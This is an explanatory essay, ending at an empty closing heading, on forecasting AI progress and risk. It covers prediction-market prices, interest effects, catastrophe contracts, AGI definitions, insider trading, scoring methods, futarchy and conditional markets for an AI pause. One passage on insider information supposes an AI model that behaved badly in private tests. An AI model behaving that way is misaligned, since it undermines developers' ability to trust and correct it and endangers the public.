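Polymarket also has a market on the top AI company of 2026, in which traders strongly favored Anthropic, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*. In October, traders put the chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presented this as a 94% chance that AI investments would hold up. This is an overstatement, because AI stocks could fall a good deal without meeting the contract's definition of a burst.

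| Platform | Example of an AI question it has listed | Deadline | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Whose AI model will lead a public ranking? | Weeks to a year | Real money |
| Polymarket | Which will be the top AI company of 2026? | End of 2026 | Real money |
| Polymarket | What will Anthropic be worth when it lists? | End of 2027 | Real money |
| Metaculus | Will OpenAI file for a listing before March 15, 2026? | Months | Small prizes |
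| Metaculus | When will the first "weakly general" AI appear? | None | Reputation |
| Manifold | Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030? | 2030 | Play money |

In these examples, real money goes to fairly near-term contests between companies, as Whitaker and Mazlish's account of gamblers would predict. Six examples are too few to establish the pattern, and people may simply find company rankings more interesting than research milestones. A proper test would compare trading volume across all AI markets by subject and time left. Alexander complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, which leaves out most of what a government or an AI company would want to know.

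### What waiting does to a price

Suppose a share pays $1 if an AI system reaches some milestone within ten years, and Ana is 90% sure that one will. If she can earn 5% a year in a savings account, an expected 90 cents in ten years is worth 0.90 / 1.05¹⁰ = 55 cents to her today. She won't pay more than that, so a reader who takes a price of 55 cents as a 55% chance will underestimate how confident she is.

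Waiting can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and Yes sells for 7 cents. Ben can bet against it by buying No for 93 cents, which will pay 97 cents on average. His expected return is 4.3%, less than the 5% he would earn in the savings account. Betting against the event has a higher expected return than the account only if Yes sells for more than about 7.6 cents.

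More generally, if traders believe the chance is p, the interest rate is r and the wait is T years, none of them has a reason to trade while the price is between

p / (1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

At 5% interest, these are the ranges in cents:

| Traders' belief | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3–8 | 2–24 | 2–40 |
| 50% | 48–52 | 39–61 | 31–69 |
| 90% | 86–90 | 71–92 | 55–94 |

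On a ten-year question, a price of 60 cents is therefore consistent with a belief of either 50% or 90%.

Traders also have to disagree strongly before a long bet makes sense for both of them. Ana and Ben together put in $1 and take out $1 ten years later, while the savings account would have turned it into $1.63. Both can expect to beat the account only if their beliefs are at least 63 percentage points apart. For a one-year bet, 5 points is enough. The effect is small for short contracts such as the one on the AI bubble. With 82 days left and a price of 6 cents, people who believed the chance was 5% had no reason to bet against it, so this effect distorted the price by at most about a point.

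A platform can fix much of this by paying interest on the money behind open positions. Kalshi has done this generally, and Polymarket has done it for some long-dated markets. If Ana's stake earns the same 5% as her savings account, she loses no interest by waiting and can pay up to 90 cents.

Professional traders are harder to satisfy because they compare a long bet with their other trades. Someone who can earn 20% a year on short contests would pay at most 78 cents for a one-year share that they think has a 90% chance of paying $1, even if their stake earns 5% interest. For a ten-year bet, traders would also have to trust the platform to survive that long, and Intrade closed while bets on later events were still open.

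### Bets on a catastrophe

Nobody can profit from a correct bet that AI will wipe out humanity. In a real-money market, a Yes share on extinction would be worthless even to someone who thought extinction was likely, so its price couldn't reflect that belief, even if the market paid interest.

Smaller disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Even fully backed shares might go unpaid if banks, the blockchain or the stablecoin's issuer stopped working. The event itself may also make a payout worth much more or less to a trader.

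Let v be the value of a dollar to a trader if the event happens, compared with its value if the event doesn't happen. It includes the chance of collecting the dollar. Ignoring interest, a trader who believes the chance is p is willing to buy Yes at any price below

p × v / (p × v + 1 − p)

For someone who believes the chance is 30%, the highest price depends heavily on v:

| If the event happens | v | Highest price for Yes |
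|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0¢ |
| Only one winner in 20 can collect | 0.05 | 2¢ |
| AI makes the trader so rich that an extra dollar matters a fifth as much | 0.2 | 8¢ |
| The trader's life doesn't change | 1 | 30¢ |
| The trader loses their job to AI and needs money twice as much | 2 | 46¢ |

The last trader is buying insurance, which is a good reason to trade but makes the price too high as a forecast. A sponsor can't correct for all this with a single formula, because v differs from person to person.

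In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan, who bet that it wouldn't, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky has to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend his winnings before any disaster. But repaying double after 13 years is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so the terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thought the end was. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. A market couldn't remove that risk by locking up the $200 in advance, because Yudkowsky would then have had less money to spend than if he hadn't bet.

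### Milestones and stand-ins

On most AI questions, people will be around to collect their winnings, but they may not agree on what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert on a standing panel gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median superforecaster gave 2047. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027.

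Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if it does arrive by then, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

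Lifland and colleagues' milestone covers only AI research, and their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and give up AI. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so a market would have to rely on someone's opinion to settle a contract on it.

Other definitions of AGI differ too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey about machines that can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared several forecasters using a looser definition that covers most purely cognitive labor, but concedes that it doesn't fit all of their forecasts well. A chart of such forecasts may partly show differences in what people mean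 by AGI.

One solution is to let people judge the outcome. The panel's AGI question resolves Yes if more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. A 2022 tournament instead relied on one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, to affirm that AGI exists by 2030. This gives a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion, including how strict his standard for AGI is.

Metaculus tried to rely on tests instead of opinions. Its question on the first "weakly general" AI, which opened in 2020, originally required a single system to pass a Loebner Prize-style Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on SAT math and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Loebner Prize has since ended, and developers of useful language models have had little reason to teach them that game. A harder version of the question required the AI to assemble a model car. A system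 could do nearly all office work and still fail these tests, so the date when one passes could be years away from the change people care about.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to test AI, also become uninformative once AI can solve most of the problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A question about the top score in 2028 would now reveal almost nothing about AI's mathematical ability that year.

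A benchmark can also stop matching what it stands for well before then. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right, even though AI beat many of their benchmark forecasts. Someone who cared about jobs and followed only benchmarks would have been misled. In mathematics, the benchmark was a better guide than Todd expected, because he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights.

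### Employees who know the answer

Staff at an AI company learn about release dates, test results and stock market plans before anyone else. This makes market making expensive, because market makers lose money when they trade with people who already know the answer. Suppose Yes and No are equally likely, a fraction f of traders know the answer, and the rest pick a side at random. To break even, a market maker has to sell Yes shares at 50 + 50f cents and buy them at 50 − 50f. If one trader in ten knows the answer, the gap between the two prices is 10 cents, and if half do, it is 50 cents.

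A football match attracts thousands of fans for every player or coach. A question about a company's next training run may mostly interest people who work in AI, so f could be much higher. Sponsors can cover the market maker's losses, but they would be paying employees for information that might become public a few days later anyway.

Employees can also sometimes change the outcome of a question. A manager who has bet on a release date could delay the release by a day. A research team could choose which test results to publish, or enter a version of its model tuned for a particular ranking.

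The inside information most valuable to outsiders would be about danger, such as a model that behaved badly in private tests. A contract on whether a company will report a serious incident by June could in principle give them early warning, though Polymarket's prices gave little warning of the strike on Iran. If the company bans its staff from trading, other traders are at less risk of betting against insiders, but the price no longer reflects trades by the best-informed people.

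Rahman and colleagues list several open questions about insiders, including whether anyone can identify their trades from blockchain data with reasonable precision and whether markets with insider trading are more accurate.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, is one of the best tests of long-range AI forecasts. It brought together superforecasters and experts in areas relevant to human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved.

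Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition math) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
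| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But they all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

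Forecasters in the tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the results don't show that forecasters underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters did no better than either assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

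In the tournament, people with better scores on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people with worse scores. This gives sponsors little reason to trust someone's forecast about extinction because that person is good at short-range questions.

Todd found the same mistake in his October 2026 review, which covers a later period. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with other people's.

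| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, higher than most | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
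| AI solves a major open math problem | Median AI researcher in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Task length here means the time a person would need. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Leaders have a commercial reason to be optimistic, so their good record over 18 months of rapid progress doesn't show that they would notice a slowdown.

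These forecasts all missed because forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark as equally difficult, but going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters can't just add a fixed correction for past pessimism. Todd's later forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. In the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers considered extreme, the revenue figure for the largest company was too low, but the overall timeline was somewhat too fast, with events moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

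Some of the panel's longer-range forecasts already look too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. If Todd's 53% is for the same problems, AI had nearly reached that score four years early. The panelists have been revising their views. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

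Lifland and colleagues changed their minds much faster, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the 2027 forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecast about 2050 normally can't be scored until 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. It recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgments.

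*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. The organizer divides forecasters with good track records into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If Ana expects the other group to research the question carefully, her best prediction of their answer is usually her own honest answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modeling and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all did a quick search and said 100 million, or did nothing and said zero. If at least one of them is sure to do the modeling, and the others know it, they can expect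 to win only by giving the answer that careful work produces.

Private information is another problem. If Ana finds an important article that the other group probably hasn't seen, she does better by ignoring it. Larger groups help, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Friends in different groups can also agree on an answer in advance, but organizers can discourage this by keeping membership secret.

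Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants in June 2021. The participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. They offered prizes for accuracy in one, for matching a panel of superforecasters in another, and by lottery in the third. Lower scores are better:

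| Basis for the prizes | Error of the middle forecast | Error of the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Match with superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Matching did as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, the error of people's middle forecasts. On the secondary measure, which included their estimates of unlikely highs and lows, it did somewhat worse (p = 0.03). This matters for AI risk, where the unlikely extremes are often the main concern. The questions also resolved within four weeks, so the experiment can't show that the method works for questions about 2050.

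Reciprocal scoring cannot correct a mistake that the whole reference group shares. If an organizer in 2022 had scored forecasts of an AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad against the superforecasters' 2.3%, someone who said 30% would have had a squared error of 0.077, and someone who copied the 2.3% would have had a perfect score. Once the question resolved yes in July 2025, their Brier scores would have been 0.49 and 0.95, so reciprocal scoring would have favored the less accurate forecaster.

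Forecasts of opinions are also easy to misread. If panelists expect 30% of their colleagues to call AI progress rapid, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report after a blogger, titotal, found an error involving a question of this type, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

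Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. People forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, there is a small chance that the market ends. The market pays the last few people a flat fee and everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast toward the final one, whether or not the event ever happens.

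If the previous forecast was q₀, Ana reports q and the final forecast is r, her payment is

b × [r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

This is Hanson's market maker, except that a Yes share pays the final forecast instead of $1 or nothing. Suppose b is $100 and Ana moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, which is equivalent to buying 85 Yes shares for $51. If the final forecast is 80%, each share pays 80 cents and she gains about $17. If the final forecast is 50%, she loses about $9. As with Hanson's market maker, the sponsor's possible loss on these payments is limited.

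If the market ended with the next person, Ana could gain by exaggerating. That person would treat her forecast as evidence and move toward it, and the payment is higher when two people agree confidently. Paying the last few forecasters a flat fee prevents this, because Ana's score then always depends on someone who has seen many more forecasts, and that information dilutes the effect of any exaggeration.

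The less each person knows, the more later forecasts the market needs. Suppose everyone gets an independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap between Ana's belief and the final forecast she expects below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer might be enough, but only 54 people forecast most of the questions in the spring Metaculus Cup.

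The design discourages laziness better than reciprocal scoring. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and nobody earns anything. But the proof that honesty is a stable strategy makes the strong assumptions that forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have independent clues. People who forecast AI tend to read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, so 45 of them may have far fewer than 45 independent clues. The model also treats information as free, so it doesn't show that anyone would do a week's research to earn a payment.

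*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a market which settles on its own price is a bubble, because its shares have no value apart from what traders expect other traders to think. Srinivasan and colleagues have a partial answer. If everyone else is honest, a trader does best by being honest too, and later forecasts reflect real information. But traders could also keep following a different shared strategy, such as everyone reporting the chance of No as if it were the chance of Yes.

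There is little evidence on how people would behave in self-resolving markets. Researchers ran an ordinary market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices were right for 75% of the findings. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their payments.

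Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments with their design. A sponsor could run one on questions that resolve within months, pay everyone according to the final forecast, and check the outcomes afterwards. Copies of one AI system could cheaply serve as the last forecasters, but they wouldn't have independent clues.

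## Conditional forecasts and their use in decisions

Suppose forecasters agree that there is a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years, meaning a disaster that kills thousands of people but leaves exchanges able to pay. To decide whether to order a pause in AI training, a government needs two different numbers, the chance of a catastrophe with a pause and the chance without one. If a pause lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, it is worth ordering as long as it does less than 5% as much harm as a catastrophe would. If a pause makes no difference, even a 50% chance of catastrophe is no reason to order one.

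A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another event occurs or a decision is made. Two such forecasts, one for each choice, seem to be what the government needs.

### Bets with a refund

In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade if the condition fails. Say Ana pays 11 cents for a Yes share in a market on whether there will be a catastrophe if the government orders a pause this year. If there is no pause, she gets her 11 cents back. If there is one, her share pays $1 after a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. She can win or lose money only if there is a pause, so 11 cents is a fair price if she thinks a pause would leave an 11% chance of catastrophe. A second market, which refunds everyone if there is a pause, estimates the chance of a catastrophe without one.

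Splitting a dollar into claims gives the same result. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, split $1 into four claims, one for each combination of war or no war and US troops moving or staying. For the pause, one claim would pay $1 if there is a pause and a catastrophe, and another would pay $1 if there is a pause and no catastrophe. If the first costs 2.64 cents and the two together cost 24 cents, traders give a pause a 24% chance, and they give a catastrophe a 2.64/24 = 11% chance if there is a pause.

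Refunding bets when a policy isn't adopted makes thin liquidity worse. If a policy has a 2% chance of adoption, a bet on its effects has a 98% chance of being refunded, so hardly anyone has a reason to research those effects.

### Futarchy and the Policy Analysis Market

In 2000, Hanson proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies. His slogan was to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected officials would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a proposal if market prices implied higher welfare with it than without it.

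Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing in 2003. It would have let about 10,000 people bet on political developments in the Middle East, including combinations of events. Sample screens on its website mentioned an assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On July 28, two senators denounced the project, and one of them, Byron Dorgan, called it "useless, offensive and unbelievably stupid". The Pentagon canceled it within a day, so it never produced any prices to evaluate.

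### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Conditional prices can be accurate and still give terrible advice. In this example, with invented numbers, the government can see whether conditions are alarming, but traders can't:

| Conditions | Chance of these conditions | Chance of a pause | Catastrophe risk with a pause | Catastrophe risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 15% | 30% |
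| Calm | 80% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

A pause lowers the risk in both rows. In 100 such situations, the government pauses 24 times, 16 of them in alarming conditions. The correct conditional forecast with a pause is (16 × 15% + 8 × 3%) / 24 = 11%. Of the 76 situations without a pause, only 4 are alarming, so the forecast without a pause is (4 × 30% + 72 × 5%) / 76 = 6.3%.

Traders who understand all this will still set prices of 11 and 6.3 cents, because they would lose money at any others. An official who compares the two prices will conclude that a pause adds almost 5 points of risk. To find the real effect, the official has to apply each choice to the same mix of conditions. Always pausing gives a risk of 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.4%, and never pausing gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so pausing lowers the risk by 4.6 points.

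Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(catastrophe | pause) and the second as P(catastrophe | do(pause)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares the problem to research on vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

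### Two coins and the 2025 debate

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision, so that no official acts on private information, doesn't work either, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade shares in each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organizer flips the coin whose shares have the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

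Ana should pay more for coin B, even though coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. If B always lands heads, she wins. If it always lands tails, somebody may find out before trading ends, in which case its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey read the argument and tried this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Before the reveal, the traders bid coin B far above coin A. Dynomight conceded in a later post that the prices were right by the close.

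But Dynomight also described a version in which prices can stay wrong until trading ends. Suppose each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organizer ends trading immediately and an equal chance that the organizer reveals coin B. Half the time, trading ends before the reveal, and a share in B has a 59% chance of winning. The other half of the time, the share either wins or is refunded. Leaving out the refunds, a share in B wins 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74% of the time, so it is worth 74 cents. If trading ends before the reveal, the organizer flips B, the worse coin, because its price is misleadingly high.

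In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices were badly biased in Bailey's experiment, and that in Dynomight's new version they stay biased right up to the decision. He thinks the bias arises only when traders set prices, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. The pause example follows this sequence too. To avoid the bias, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins.

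Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix a market that cancels bets when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about every case in which the bets go ahead but disagree about the canceled ones. They expect the same payments, so they will bid the same amount, even though they disagree about what the action would do. Hanson doesn't need to dispute this, because his remedies change who knows what and when the decision is made, not the payouts. He has a stake in the debate, since the blockchain project MetaDAO hired him as a paid adviser in February 2025 (CoinDesk, *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser*, 2025), but his slides from 2002 already listed "decision selection bias" as a problem.

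### Remedies for the pause market

The most direct remedy is for officials to publish what they know before trading ends. Prices would then move to 15 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one in an alarming year, and to 3 cents and 5 cents in a calm year. The organizer could also open separate markets for alarming and calm conditions from the start, if anyone could write a clear rule for telling them apart.

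When the information is secret, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests letting the people who have it trade. This would work in principle, but the price would reveal a classified test result, and an official with money on the outcome could make whichever decision won the bet.

Hanson also recommends announcing when the decision will happen and using only prices from shortly before it. A company can do this with a board meeting. But a government that orders a pause after a sudden incident may have only a few hours, and it may be acting on facts that traders haven't heard.

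In theory, the most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those. The government could roll a 20-sided die before each decision and, on a 20, flip a coin to decide whether to pause. The prices should then be 5.4 and 10 cents, because the coin flip doesn't depend on how alarming the conditions are. If all the bets counted, randomizing 5% of decisions wouldn't be enough, and the prices would still be about 10.4 and 6.4 cents.

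It is difficult to get anyone to trade. Suppose the price with a pause is 10 cents, and Ana knows it should be 5.4 cents. She can buy No for 90 cents and gain an average of 4.6 cents a share if the bet counts, but it counts only one time in 40 and is otherwise refunded. Her expected gain is therefore about a ninth of a cent, less than her 90 cents would earn in ten days at 5% interest. But somebody who wants to influence the government could move the price and nearly always get a refund.

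Hanson's less disruptive version is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that the organization was about to adopt. A reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to be about those random rejections, and the pause example shows that they would. Two-thirds of pauses happen in alarming conditions, so if the die cancels a planned pause, the risk is 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 5% = 21.7%. The risk is 11% when the pause goes ahead, so the comparison correctly shows that the pauses the government chooses cut the risk roughly in half. A market on all cases without a pause would still give only 6.6%.

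No sensible government would let a die roll cancel a pause that it believed would prevent a catastrophe. Decision makers also can't randomize other people's decisions. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post defending futarchy, worries about a lawsuit from Apple and points out that there is no way to commit Apple to rolling dice. Random choice is therefore better suited to an organization making many small decisions of its own, such as which grants to fund. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets but would treat their prices like any other observational statistics.

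### Markets that govern blockchain projects

MetaDAO has run a form of futarchy on the Solana blockchain since November 2023. Its customers are projects that issue tokens, and it measures welfare by the token's price. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a project spends too much on user rewards, and somebody proposes cutting them by 70%. Traders buy and sell the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. If the average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market, the project adopts the cut, and trades in the fail market don't count. Blockworks notes that this doesn't help with decisions that don't affect the price, such as choosing a mascot.

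Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reports that when the project Sanctum adopted the system, its first market drew over 200 trades in three hours. MetaDAO also helps new projects sell tokens. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* lists six such sales in the last quarter of 2025, after one in each of the earlier quarters. Each new project lends part of its trading pool to its decision markets, which partly solves the problem of finding market makers.

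MetaDAO's revenue then fell from $2.52 million to $556,000 in one quarter, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. The  report put the value of MetaDAO's tokens at $108 million in the summer of 2026. Most of the revenue came from fees on ordinary token trading, so it isn't evidence about how good the decisions were.

Futarchy might not work without an operator, either. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the pass price above the fail price without creating any value for token holders. It concludes that somebody has to review proposals first.

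Optimism, another blockchain project, compared futarchy with its grants council in 2025. A play-money market and the council each chose five of the same 22 applicants for a grant, aiming to increase deposits in applications on Optimism's group of blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organizers had removed 4,122 suspected bots.

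The market and the council each chose five projects, two of which were the same. After 84 days, deposits had grown by about $32.5 million more at the market's choices than at the council's. Nearly all of the difference came from one project, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market also chose the worst performer. Traders expected its top choice, Rocket Pool, to attract $59 million, but it attracted nothing, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted. Traders predicted growth of about $239 million across the market's five choices, roughly $200 million more than the actual growth.

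Traders could raise a project's chance of a grant by exaggerating how much it would grow, and they lost almost nothing by doing so because they were using play money. Even accurate predictions would have measured the wrong thing, because the market ranked projects by how much they would grow, not by how much a grant would add to that growth. A popular project that was going to grow without a grant would rank near the top.

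Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used conditional markets on Manifold to choose student research projects. Its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists nine proposals, from which the company picked three. Traders predicted whether each project would lead to a popular post, a paper, acceptance at a top conference and ten citations. These outcomes are easy to check but measure attention more than safety.

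The scoring rule was also flawed because it averaged the chance of a paper with the chances of acceptance and citations *if* there was a paper. A project with a 20% chance of a paper, but certain acceptance and citations if there was one, would have scored higher than a project with an 80% chance of a paper and even odds of each of the other two. But the second project was twice as likely to end in an accepted paper (40% against 20%). Geodesic confirmed this when a trader asked, but kept the rule because it was simple and such extreme cases seemed unlikely.

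### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts can also show which questions are worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from May 2022 to October 2023 with a method called conditional trees. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions.

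Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10% and would raise that estimate to 30% if a certain event happened, or lower it to 5% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, the average squared change in the estimate is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01. This is also how much the forecaster can expect their Brier score to improve from learning whether the event happens. For a question with two equally likely answers that would move the estimate only to 11% or 9%, the expected improvement is 0.0001, a hundredth as much.

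The institute asked eight superforecasters for the conditional forecasts needed to calculate the value of each question. On average, questions from the trees that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The result is promising, but it relies on eight people's guesses about how the answers would change their own forecasts.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the best four questions to the public, each paired with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Forecasters enter one probability for if the earlier event happens and another for if it doesn't. The final answers aren't due until 2100, so these forecasts have the same scoring problem as other extinction forecasts.

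A question can be informative without being about something a government should change. A rise in reported AI accidents might be a very good warning sign, but banning the reports wouldn't make anyone safer. The Forecasting Research Institute's current projects do include policy, and *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts for identifying promising policies.

### The US intelligence community's market

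Many institutions have tried forecasting, but few seem to have acted on the results. The US intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Later research found the forecasts more accurate than the agencies' written reports, although the psychologist David Mandel argued that it was too soon to tell.

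One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, or one for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. No agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research. The funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or about IARPA's forecasting tournament:

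| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested | 56% |
| People didn't know that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't understand the method | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain from using the forecasts, and they could lose status because the market gave a junior employee's opinion as much weight as a senior expert's. Some may also have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. One analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a real job.

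These percentages are a rough guide, because the researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and the main question was how to make future programs last, a slightly different question from why this one ended. The low figure for understanding the method may also be misleading, since most interviewees wanted to know how the system worked when asked what should accompany a forecast. Others wanted to know who had taken part.

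One interviewee said that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is often true. If evacuating an embassy costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm in an attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Revising the forecast from 40% to 20% wouldn't change the decision, but revising it from 12% to 8% would. Another interviewee complained that forecasting tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful".

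### What officials wanted

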